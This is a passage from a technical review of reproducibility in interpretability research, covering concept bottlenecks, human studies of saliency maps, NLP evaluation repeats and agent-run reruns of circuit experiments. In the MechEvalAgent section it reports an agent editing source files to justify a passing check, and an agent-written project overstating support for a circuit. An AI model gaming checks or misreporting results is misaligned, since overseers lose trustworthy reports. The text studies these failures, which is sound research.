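For the columns headed "CLIP concepts", Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concept names from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". They turned each name into a vector with CLIP's text encoder and used no concept images.

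The plain bottleneck lost 18 points on CIFAR-100 even in the original paper, so the claim of preserved performance rests mostly on the hybrid. But the hybrid is almost guaranteed to succeed, because its two parts are both linear functions of the embedding and the second is unrestricted, so together they can match any linear classifier on that embedding. For four of the six datasets, the "original network" in the comparison was such a classifier. A successful rerun of this claim therefore shows that the code and training work, but reveals little about the concepts.

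Midavaine and colleagues also tried the method on sound recordings, using AudioCLIP, a relative of CLIP that handles audio. On UrbanSound8K, the original model scored 0.613 and the hybrid with concepts taken from text scored 0.603. On ESC-50, the original model scored 0.670, but the best of the four converted versions scored only 0.410. The team presents the audio results as support for the main claim, which is hard to accept for ESC-50. A hybrid should be able to match a linear classifier on the same embeddings, so the gap may come from how the team trained the hybrid or from a difference between the models they compared.

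### The editing claim

To test editing, Yuksekgonul and colleagues created datasets from which a model would learn to rely on the wrong concept. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but none of the test photographs of tables did. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. In a second version of the edit, they also scaled up the remaining weights to keep the total the same.

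An invented example shows why the scaling matters. Suppose the class "table" has weights of 2 for dog, 1 for legs and 1 for wood. A photograph of a table without a dog scores 0 for dog, 0.8 for legs and 0.7 for wood, which gives "table" a total of 1.5. If "chair" has a total of 2, the model predicts "chair". Removing the dog weight does not change the total for "table", because the dog score is already 0. Doubling the other two weights raises that total to 3, and the model correctly predicts "table".

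The original results, averaged over ten such situations, were consistent with this. Removing the concept helped a little and rescaling helped more, but the rerun found no effect.

| | Unedited | Concept removed | Removed and rescaled | Retrained on test-type images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.750 | 0.859 |
| Rerun accuracy | 0.8637 | 0.8639 | 0.8638 | – |

Both teams also asked people to choose which concepts to remove. In the original study, 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning each edited models for nine situations. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy. They removed 3.65 concepts on average, in about 34 seconds, and every volunteer improved accuracy when averaged over the nine situations. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of concepts at random, and also greedily,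 using the test images to find the removals that helped most.

| | Unedited | Users' choice | Random choice | Greedy choice | Retrained on test-type images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 0.620 | 0.719 | 0.604 | 0.740 | 0.824 |
| Rerun accuracy | 0.822 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.747 | – |

In the rerun, users took about as long (36.6 seconds) but lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, slightly more than random removal did. Poor choices by users can't be the main reason for the drop, since greedy removal also lowered accuracy, by 7.5 points.

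A more likely reason is that the rerun's models had little wrong with them. In both tests, the unedited model in the rerun was about as accurate as the original team's model after retraining on test-type images. Editing is meant to repair the damage done by a misleading concept, so a model with hardly any damage can't be used to test whether editing works.

It is less clear why the rerun's models did so well. The instructions in the team's repository, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, are for running six situations with one seed and a settings file named for CLIP's ResNet-50. The original experiment without users had ten situations and used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If the published rerun used the repository's settings, the change of network could explain the higher starting accuracy in that experiment, but not in the user study, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues had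 also used CLIP's ResNet-50. Perhaps the training and test photographs differed less from each other in the rerun than in the original.

The rerun therefore neither confirms nor refutes the editing claim. It does show a practical risk, because people who removed concepts that looked irrelevant made a working model worse. Outsiders can't reanalyse the responses because the team withheld the user-study data under European privacy law.

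Missing material made the editing tests harder to repeat. Midavaine and colleagues list missing details and code among their problems, and they wrote some of the missing parts themselves. The original repository has instructions for learning concepts and training both types of model, but none for editing. In that repository, Yuksekgonul and colleagues now recommend the rerun as "a very detailed study" and do not dispute its conclusion.

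Koh and colleagues had warned earlier that finding a concept in a finished network does not reveal how to change that concept alone. The concepts they read out of an ordinary network had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for a model trained with a bottleneck. In a post-hoc bottleneck, a direction named "dog" may overlap with those for "fur" or "paws". Setting one weight to zero may then leave much of the information about dogs in place and remove other information that the model needs. Midavaine and colleagues saw a related problem when they mapped where in an image a concept score came from. The map highlighted the entire object when the concept named only one part.

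### Discover-then-Name

Post-hoc bottlenecks still start from a list of concepts that someone has chosen. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao and colleagues (2024) reversed the order by first looking for concepts that CLIP had already learned and then naming them. In a summary also titled *Discover-then-name*, Mahajan (2026), one of the original authors, calls this efficient because the same concepts can serve any classification task.

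The method has four steps.

1. Pass a large collection of web images, called CC3M, through CLIP to get an embedding for each.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. This is a small network that rebuilds each embedding from a few active units, or neurons, chosen from thousands. Each neuron contributes its own fixed vector.
3. Compare each neuron's vector with CLIP's text embeddings of 20,000 words, and name the neuron after the closest word.
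4. For a given task, train a linear classifier on the neurons' activity.

With *d* for a neuron's vector and *t* for a word's text embedding, the naming rule is

$$\text{name}_i = \arg\max_{w}\; \cos(d_i, t_w)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The rule returns the closest word even when the match is poor, so a neuron that corresponds to no word in the vocabulary still gets a name.

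In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) reran the experiments with an adapted version of the original code. They concluded that the core ideas were reproducible, "but not to the extent presented in the original work". The vectors of many active neurons did not align with their assigned concepts, which the team took as a sign that the model's explanations were not faithful to what it computed.

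Byrman and colleagues could not repeat the original training exactly. According to their repository, only about 68% of the links to CC3M images still worked in February 2025, while the original team had downloaded the collection in December 2023. Byrman's team also used only one file in ten from Places365, a set of scene photographs, to save computing time. An autoencoder trained on fewer images may learn different or less distinct neurons, so the missing data could explain some of the shortfall. But even with more data, the naming rule would still give every neuron a name, however bad its best match.

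A low cosine does not by itself prove that a name is wrong, because the neuron's vector comes from images and the name's vector comes from text. People's judgements are a useful separate check. Byrman and colleagues retrained the autoencoder with an extra term that pulled each neuron's vector towards the text embedding of its name. At full strength, this term would raise the average cosine to about 1. They found that a strength of 0.0001 worked best, which gave an average cosine of about 0.54 after 30 passes through the data.

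They then compared the two versions in a user study. The retrained version's concepts were more interpretable, and the difference was statistically significant. That version classified slightly less accurately. The study supports their naming method over the one in their own rerun, but it can't show how well the names fitted the neurons in the autoencoder that Rao and colleagues trained.

### Why accuracy can be reproduced without meaning

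In both cases, the central method held up better than the claims that depended on what the concepts meant. Two cases are too few to show a general pattern, and other differences may have contributed. The editing experiment was the only one for which the original repository gave no instructions. The mismatch between neurons and names came from a closer look at the concepts, not from a failure to reproduce a published number.

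There is a good theoretical reason to expect the pattern, though: a bottleneck can classify well even when its concepts are meaningless. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the correct score for a class is *a* − *b*. Someone picks two arbitrary directions and calls them "fur" and "wheels". The fur score is *a* + 2*b* and the wheels score is 2*a* + *b*. A classifier that subtracts fur from wheels gets

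$$(2a + b) - (a + 2b) = a - b$$

which is exactly right. The model appears to explain that wheels count for the class and fur counts against it, but neither score has anything to do with fur or wheels.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If the embeddings vary in only *m* independent directions, *m* random concepts are enough for a classifier to recover the original network's predictions. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts, and bottlenecks built from meaningful concepts did only slightly better than random ones of the same size. The paper cites the rerun by Midavaine and colleagues as earlier evidence that random concepts can perform well.

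This makes the confirmed accuracy claims weaker support for the concepts. It also suggests another explanation for one of the original results. On CIFAR-100, replacing labelled concepts with CLIP concepts raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.600, but it also increased the number of concepts from 170 to 527, so some of the gain may come from having more directions.

To measure the meaning of concept scores separately, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of objects with known shape, colour and texture. They trained bottlenecks on concept labels from several sources. To assign each image to one of 36 classes, they then compared a classifier learned from the concept scores with the correct rule, which works only if the scores mean what they should.

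| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct on the task's images | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, images of a different kind | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

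The learned classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts are right. Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancelled out during training, unlike consistent errors such as marking "boat" whenever there is water. With Grounding DINO, 85% of concepts were correct but only 4% of classes. The detector rarely recognized the concepts, but most concepts are absent from any one image, so answering "absent" is usually correct.

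These numbers probably overstate how badly automatic labels do on ordinary photographs, because Grounding DINO was trained on natural images and the test used geometric shapes on a white background. The second row is more worrying for post-hoc bottlenecks. The labels there are correct, and the failure comes only from concept images that look different from the task's images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concept images from a separate dataset in every experiment except the one on birds.

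Neither rerun tested TCAV scores, or ACE and CRAFT, which automatically extract concepts from images. However, post-hoc bottlenecks use the same CAVs as TCAV, and *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found that different sets of concept images led to very different explanations.

Even the measures used to judge concept names need checking. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether 18 of them responded properly to missing or extra concept labels, and only five passed. *AnyBottle* (2026) recommends that people review the names, which is more realistic when a method selects a few dozen concepts for a task than when it keeps thousands. Review can also catch a correctly named concept that the model uses for the wrong reason.

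## Studies with human participants

Researchers often claim that the maps or concepts produced by attribution methods help people predict what a model will do, or notice when it is wrong. Three studies tested this by having participants predict a classifier's output, and the results ranged from a very large benefit to none. Much of that range probably comes from differences between the tasks, because results varied just as widely between tasks within a single study. Repeating the same experiment with new participants would show how much of the variation is due to chance, but such repeats seem to be rare.

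### Predicting a classifier's output

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, recruited 64 people with a technical background. Each person predicted whether a network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. For each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw a saliency map beside each of these examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. Nobody saw a map for the photograph whose result they had to predict.

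Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly (standard deviation 11.0), compared with 55.1% (10.8) for those without. If maps had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045). The gain of 5.6 points is less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0 to 11 points, which is the range of true gains reasonably compatible with the data.

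The low accuracy of both groups partly reflects the choice of photographs. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The difference between the groups is more informative, because both saw the same photographs. It seems to come mostly from the four photographs in which the network missed an animal that was there. Participants with maps predicted 43.8% of these misses, and those without maps predicted about 30%, as inferred from the published averages. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution, however, that they did not design the study to separate the network's successes from its different kinds of error.

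Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a similar task in three scenarios:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The network separated two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart.
- **Foxes.** A network trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

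They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz and attention checks. Each worker was assigned one scenario and one of eight conditions, with about 30 people in each combination. The worker studied five images with the network's predictions, predicted its output for seven new images, and then repeated this twice with other images. Explanations appeared only during the study phases, so participants had to apply what they learned from them to new images. In the two animal scenarios, the network was wrong on half of the images, so a person who always named the right animal would score 50%.

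One group saw no explanations, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the network. The control group tests whether seeing any map improves performance, for example by making people look harder. Alqaraawi and colleagues had no such group, so some of the small gain they found could come from seeing any map.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and occlusion hides one patch at a time.

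| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

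For huskies and wolves, three methods beat no explanation by a statistically significant margin: Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034). For leaves, the three were the plain gradient (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03). For foxes, the differences among the eight groups were not statistically significant.

The plain gradient was the least useful of the six methods for huskies and wolves but nearly the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckled maps suit fine details such as leaf veins, while Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit a broad feature such as a snowy background. For the foxes, they suspect that a map can show which regions the network uses but not which features it detects there, which matters when both animals have similar ears and snouts. In support, they found that the highlighted regions of the two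 classes looked most alike in this scenario. This evidence is weak because the three scenarios differ in many other ways.

Two of these results agree with earlier work. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) asked people whether they trusted a network that classified huskies and wolves, before and after seeing explanations, and also found that the explanations showed that the network relied on the background. Shen and Huang (2020) found no benefit from attribution methods on ImageNet.

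### CRAFT on the same benchmark

To compare methods, Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people trained with explanations by the accuracy of people trained without them:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

Grad-CAM's utility for huskies and wolves is therefore 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. A later team can test a new method on new people and use the old group's score as the denominator. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) did this for concept-based explanations. All four members of the earlier team also worked on *CRAFT*, so this was not an independent test of the benchmark.

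CRAFT cuts images of a class into crops and records the network's activations for each. It then looks for a small set of vectors whose weighted sums roughly reproduce every crop's activations, with no negative weights. These vectors are CAVs, but CRAFT finds them without labelled concept images. It ranks the concepts by how much the class score varies when their weights change at random, and draws a heatmap for each concept. The new participants saw the full CRAFT explanations, CRAFT's concepts without heatmaps, or concepts from ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments.

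| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier participants) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Best saliency map (earlier participants) | 82.5 | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

Fel and colleagues claim a significant improvement in two of the three scenarios, but they report no test or confidence interval for these scores. The groups had between 22 and 32 people. (For huskies and wolves, the group sizes add up to 76, although the stated total is 84.)

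The improvement for huskies and wolves is probably real. CRAFT beat Grad-CAM by 12 points, and if every answer were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points. For leaves, CRAFT did much better than no explanation. Its lead over SmoothGrad was only 1.1 points, or about a quarter of a question on a 21-question test, which is well within chance.

Reusing the old groups saves money, but it also means that any change in the pool of online workers looks like an effect of the new method. Colin and colleagues favoured workers with a "Master" rating or 10,000 completed tasks, while Fel and colleagues required 5,000. In the fox results, all three new groups did worse than every earlier group, including the one that saw meaningless maps. Either concepts mislead people about foxes or the new participants were worse at the task, and telling which would require a new group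 without explanations.

Fel and colleagues ran two more experiments to check whether CRAFT's concepts become clearer when the method splits them into narrower ones. In the first, 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 laypeople tried to find the odd one out among five image crops. Splitting the concepts raised the experts' accuracy from 70.2% to 74.8% (p = 0.18) and the laypeople's from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). The gains of 4.6 and 5.9 points are nearly the same, so the different p-values don't show that splitting helped only laypeople. In the second experiment, both groups chose the narrower concept as the better match for an image crop about 75% of the time.

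### Why the results differ

The scenario alone could explain the different results. With the same procedure and recruitment method, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points for huskies and wolves and lowered it by 6 for foxes. The 5.6 points that Alqaraawi and colleagues found for LRP fall between these values, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The husky network also followed one simple rule, which a few maps can reveal. The cat-and-horse network had learned to recognize 20 kinds of object and probably had no such rule.

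Almost everything else differed too:

| | Alqaraawi and colleagues | Colin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People per condition | 32 with maps, 32 without | About 30 |
| Background | Technical | Online workers |
| Payment | £8, plus £0.50 per correct answer | $1.40 |
| Intended length | Up to 40 minutes | 5 to 8 minutes |
| Examples studied | 12 for each test photograph | 15 in total |
| Attribution methods | LRP | Six others |

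The two teams also set different standards for a positive result. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested one main comparison for the maps. Colin and colleagues compared eight groups, so they used a stricter test. In their leaf scenario, a gain of 8.3 points (Integrated Gradients) was significant and a gain of 7.4 points (Grad-CAM) was not. The 5.6-point gain that was a positive finding in the other study would not have been significant there. A later section on statistical power discusses how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

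Automated scores cannot replace these experiments. Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score and found a weak and, if anything, inverse relationship, with some of the methods that had the best deletion scores helping people least. A rerun that confirms a ranking by deletion score is therefore little evidence that the top method helps users.

### Repeating human evaluations in language processing

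The best evidence on whether studies with people can be repeated comes from the related field of language processing, where researchers often ask people to judge the output of text-generating systems. A project called ReproHum set out to repeat a sample of these evaluations in several laboratories, and *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened.

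The team found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept 116, after excluding those that, for example, would cost too much to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the 116 contained enough public information for a repeat, and in 59 even the number of participants was unclear. The team wrote to every paper's authors but got replies for only 39% of the papers. Many who replied could not help, most often because they had since left a student position and nobody had kept the files. The team ended up with full details for 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

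Belz and colleagues chose six of these experiments to repeat, then found flaws, errors or bugs in five of them. Exact repeats would have copied the mistakes, so they decided instead to standardize each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two laboratories run the new version. The corrected versions would no longer be the same experiments as the originals.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight later repeats of six experiments. They measure closeness with a coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average. They call values up to about 10 good, values up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. Results for five of the experiments were:

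| What people judged | Coefficient of variation | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries (two repeats) | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

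The two measures can disagree. In the readability experiment, the new participants gave clearly lower scores (3.85 instead of 4.71 out of 5 for the main system) but put the three systems in the same order. If the original claim was that one system is better than another, the repeat supports it. The two contradictory repeats on summaries disagree less than they seem to, because the repeat that reversed the order gave the systems nearly equal average ranks (1.46 and 1.49).

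Small panels probably explain some of the poor results. Only two people judged the definitions, and for one system the share in which both found an error rose from 16% to 57%. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences between identical experiments to the sample of people or test items and to poor experimental practice.

None of the six experiments concerned explanations of a model's predictions. A closer case is Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, who repeated part of an evaluation of fact-checking explanations, short texts that justify a verdict on a news claim. Three doctoral students ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were:

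| | Written by people | Model trained to explain and predict together | Model trained only to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Repeat | 1.58 | 1.83 | 2.03 |

The order was the same, although one of the three new raters preferred the jointly trained model to the human texts. Agreement among raters was low in both studies (0.26 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect), so the averages hide a lot of disagreement. The students judged the quality of a text, not whether an explanation helps someone predict a model's behavior.

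For attribution and concept-based methods, the nearest equivalent is Midavaine and colleagues' repeat of the model-editing study, but their models had too few flaws to test the claim. The prediction studies are better candidates for a direct repeat than most of the papers in the ReproHum sample, because Alqaraawi and colleagues published their data and Colin and colleagues released both data and software. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one method in one scenario costs about $50.

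## Reruns of experiments on language-model internals, some done by AI agents

Researchers also apply attribution to the internal parts of language models, and some now rerun these experiments with AI agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision. Agents reduce the work of rerunning an experiment, but someone still has to decide whether a difference between two results matters. This is difficult because the results can change a lot with the sample of prompts, the settings of the method or the word at which the effect is measured.

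### How researchers find a circuit

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers. Each layer contains components that take the outputs of earlier components as input, and researchers call each of these connections an edge. A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

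To find a circuit, researchers score each edge by its effect on the output. They run the model on a prompt, then run it again while one edge carries the value it would have had on an altered prompt, for example one with different names. The score of edge *e* is

$$S(e) = Y(\text{prompt, with } e \text{ from the altered prompt}) - Y(\text{prompt})$$

Here *Y* measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If changing one edge lowers *Y* from 3.0 to 1.8, that edge scores −1.2. Researchers average each edge's scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects as the circuit.

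Computing exact scores takes two runs of the model for every edge and prompt, so 30,000 edges and 100 prompts require six million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a faster approximation that multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient of *Y*. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the original and altered prompts, much as Integrated Gradients does for images.

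### How much circuits change with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how stable these circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, each with about a billion weights. The three tasks were the John-and-Mary task, choosing a verb that agrees with a noun, and completing a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year.

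For their main test they used the bootstrap, which imitates collecting a new sample. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again in each one. They also tried new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges found in both by the number found in at least one, so identical circuits score 1. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

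| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 under the bootstrap for calling a circuit stable, which means sharing 89% of edges.

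They conclude from the three rows that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in wording. The table is weak evidence for this, partly because the last row covers fewer tasks than the others, as they didn't paraphrase the verb prompts. In addition, new datasets of the same size as the original should vary about as much as bootstrap samples, so the large gap between the first two rows suggests that the tests differed in some other way.

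Variation in edge scores across prompts can explain the low bootstrap overlap. On GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so an edge just above the cut-off can easily change places with one just below it.

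### Different circuits with the same error

Méloux and colleagues also changed the method's settings while keeping the data fixed. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared seven circuits with a median circuit, which matched one of the seven exactly. The table lists the matching circuit first, then four others. The shared-edge counts are calculated from the published sizes and overlaps.

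| Method | Averaging over prompts | Replacement value for an edge | Edges | Circuit error | Overlap with median circuit | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Sum | Average value | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 | 28 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Value from altered prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 | 16 |
| EAP | Sum | Value from altered prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG on activations | Sum | Value from altered prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 0.098 | 4 |
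| EAP-IG | Median | Value from altered prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 3 |

The 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the 28-edge one, yet their overlap is only 0.571. A low overlap can therefore result from either a different cut-off or a different mechanism. The 10-edge circuit is a more serious case because it shares only three edges with the median circuit but matches the model almost as often. Both pass the usual test of a circuit. A rerun that finds a different circuit with the same error therefore contradicts the claim that the original circuit is unique, but not the claim that the original reproduces the behaviour.

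On the John-and-Mary task, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but all seven circuits had errors between 0.69 and 0.82. Circuits that reproduce the behaviour so poorly are not good evidence of how stable a successful explanation would be. Méloux and colleagues also point out that their measure counts all edges equally, so a few important edges might remain while weaker ones change.

All of these comparisons use the same trained model. If a second team trains a new one, edges can't be meaningfully compared by name, because the numbering of components within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes other grounds for comparison, including what a component does, when it appears during training and where it sits in the network. Trott tested the last two on nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models, looking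 for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that focus on the preceding token. These heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably more. A rerun on a new seed could therefore find such a head, but not in the published layer.

### MechEvalAgent

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, which uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to check interpretability projects by running their code. One agent repeats the experiment from the plan and the code without seeing the original report, and another compares the two sets of results. Other agents check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the findings hold on a new model or new data.

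They tested it on 30 projects, ten by human researchers and 20 by AI agents. The agents' projects were ten attempts to replicate known findings and ten studies of open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. More than 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, results and conclusions were consistent.

A project could fail because of an early error that the next block of code corrected, so these rates don't mean that 90% of the findings were irreproducible. The reproducibility list has up to 11 items, including whether any block crashes or repeats another. Human experts agreed with MechEvalAgent's verdict on repeated code in only 30–40% of projects.

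Bai and colleagues also ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. If each of the 11 checks wrongly failed a sound project 5% of the time, independently in each run, about 82% of sound projects would fail at least one check. But the three runs agreed on most checks in over 90% of projects, so chance errors probably explain only part of the high failure rate.

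One human-written project on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for its tests against attacks, and another included a notebook that would not open. None of the 20 agent-written projects reported adequate measures of uncertainty, while 60% of the human-written ones did. In one agent-written project, the agent wrote that its results strongly supported a known circuit, although in its own test the circuit achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating the published finding from its training data.

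Three of the authors were the human experts, one for each project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts identified and 51 they had missed. Overall agreement was above 80%, but it fell to about 45% on average when the evaluating agent could not run code. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the agent usually took under 30 minutes for agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones. In early tests, however, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

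### A correlation of 0.66 or 0.72

One of the agent-written projects looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to predict acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". MechEvalAgent's rerun found an overlapping circuit, but the correlation used to evaluate it was 0.72 instead of 0.66. The checklist allows a deviation of up to 5%, so MechEvalAgent marked the result as not reproduced. The same thing happened in all three runs.

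The results differed because the original agent's code calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which the agent had not disclosed. The rerun followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset.

Bai and colleagues report no estimate of how much this correlation varies by chance, but its likely size is easy to approximate. If each example contributes one independent pair of values, the standard method for correlations (Fisher's transformation) gives a 95% confidence interval of

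$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.66) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{20-3}}\right) \approx 0.31 \text{ to } 0.85$$

A value of 0.72 is well inside this range, but the 5% rule accepts only values between about 0.63 and 0.69. Even if the true correlation were exactly 0.66, about four in five new samples of 20 examples would give a correlation outside those limits.

The flag therefore did not justify a verdict that the result had failed to reproduce. The three runs agreed, but they all used the full dataset, so they could not show how much a sample of 20 varies. The flag was still useful as a prompt to inspect the code, since it uncovered a choice that the report should have disclosed. Human evaluators had found no problem with the project. A fixed percentage can serve as a quick first screen, but the tolerance for a verdict should depend on the number of examples.

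### Mechanist

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, built a system of agents that proposes and tests explanations of model behaviour. To see how well it carries out experiments, they had it rerun 16 published papers. The system received only the claim to be tested, without the paper or its code, so these were re-implementations with less guidance than usual. Wang and colleagues compared it with Claude Code and with AI-Scientist, an earlier automated research system.

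Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how reliable each rerun experiment was, and Mechanist did better than both alternatives. However, the judges did not score whether the original claims held, so the scores don't show how many of the 16 papers replicate.

The examples show what earned a higher score. In one experiment, Mechanist used the specified technique for steering a model's behaviour, while Claude Code substituted another. Mechanist also used separate data to choose the strength of its interventions, whereas Claude Code used a fixed value. In a rerun, a negative result from a substituted method or a badly chosen strength would not count against the original claim.

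Wang and colleagues report the agreement between human and model judges only in a figure, as rank correlations. These show whether the judges put the reruns in the same order, not whether they gave similar scores. If people gave three reruns 2, 3 and 4 out of 10 and a model gave them 7, 8 and 9, the rank correlation would be perfect even though the model's scores were five points higher. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 16 papers.

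Both model judges came from the same model families as the system's agents, so they were not entirely independent of it. In the paper's case studies, Claude Opus 4.7 powered the main agents and GPT-5.4 reviewed their results. Shared preferences could raise the scores, which makes the human ratings stronger evidence. But human judges can't rule out that the underlying model read a paper during training, in which case withholding it from the agent doesn't help.

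The new findings in *Mechanist* also need to be rerun, but the paper describes one case study inconsistently, so a second team would have to ask which details are correct. In that study, a "teacher" model was trained to give unsafe laboratory advice, and a "student" model was then trained on the teacher's answers after a filter had removed the unsafe ones. The student responded unsafely to 48.6% of test questions, up from 20.3% before training. Such experiments normally start the teacher and student from the same model. The main text lists Qwen3.5-9B for both, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the teacher. The appendix also gives two sizes for the student's training set, 2,321 and 2,380 examples.

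### Where to measure a sparse autoencoder's units

Sparse autoencoders, which Rao and colleagues used to find concepts in CLIP, can also split a language model's activations into units that each ideally represent one recognizable feature. To test whether a unit matters, researchers switch it off at one token, usually the one where it is most active, and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change.

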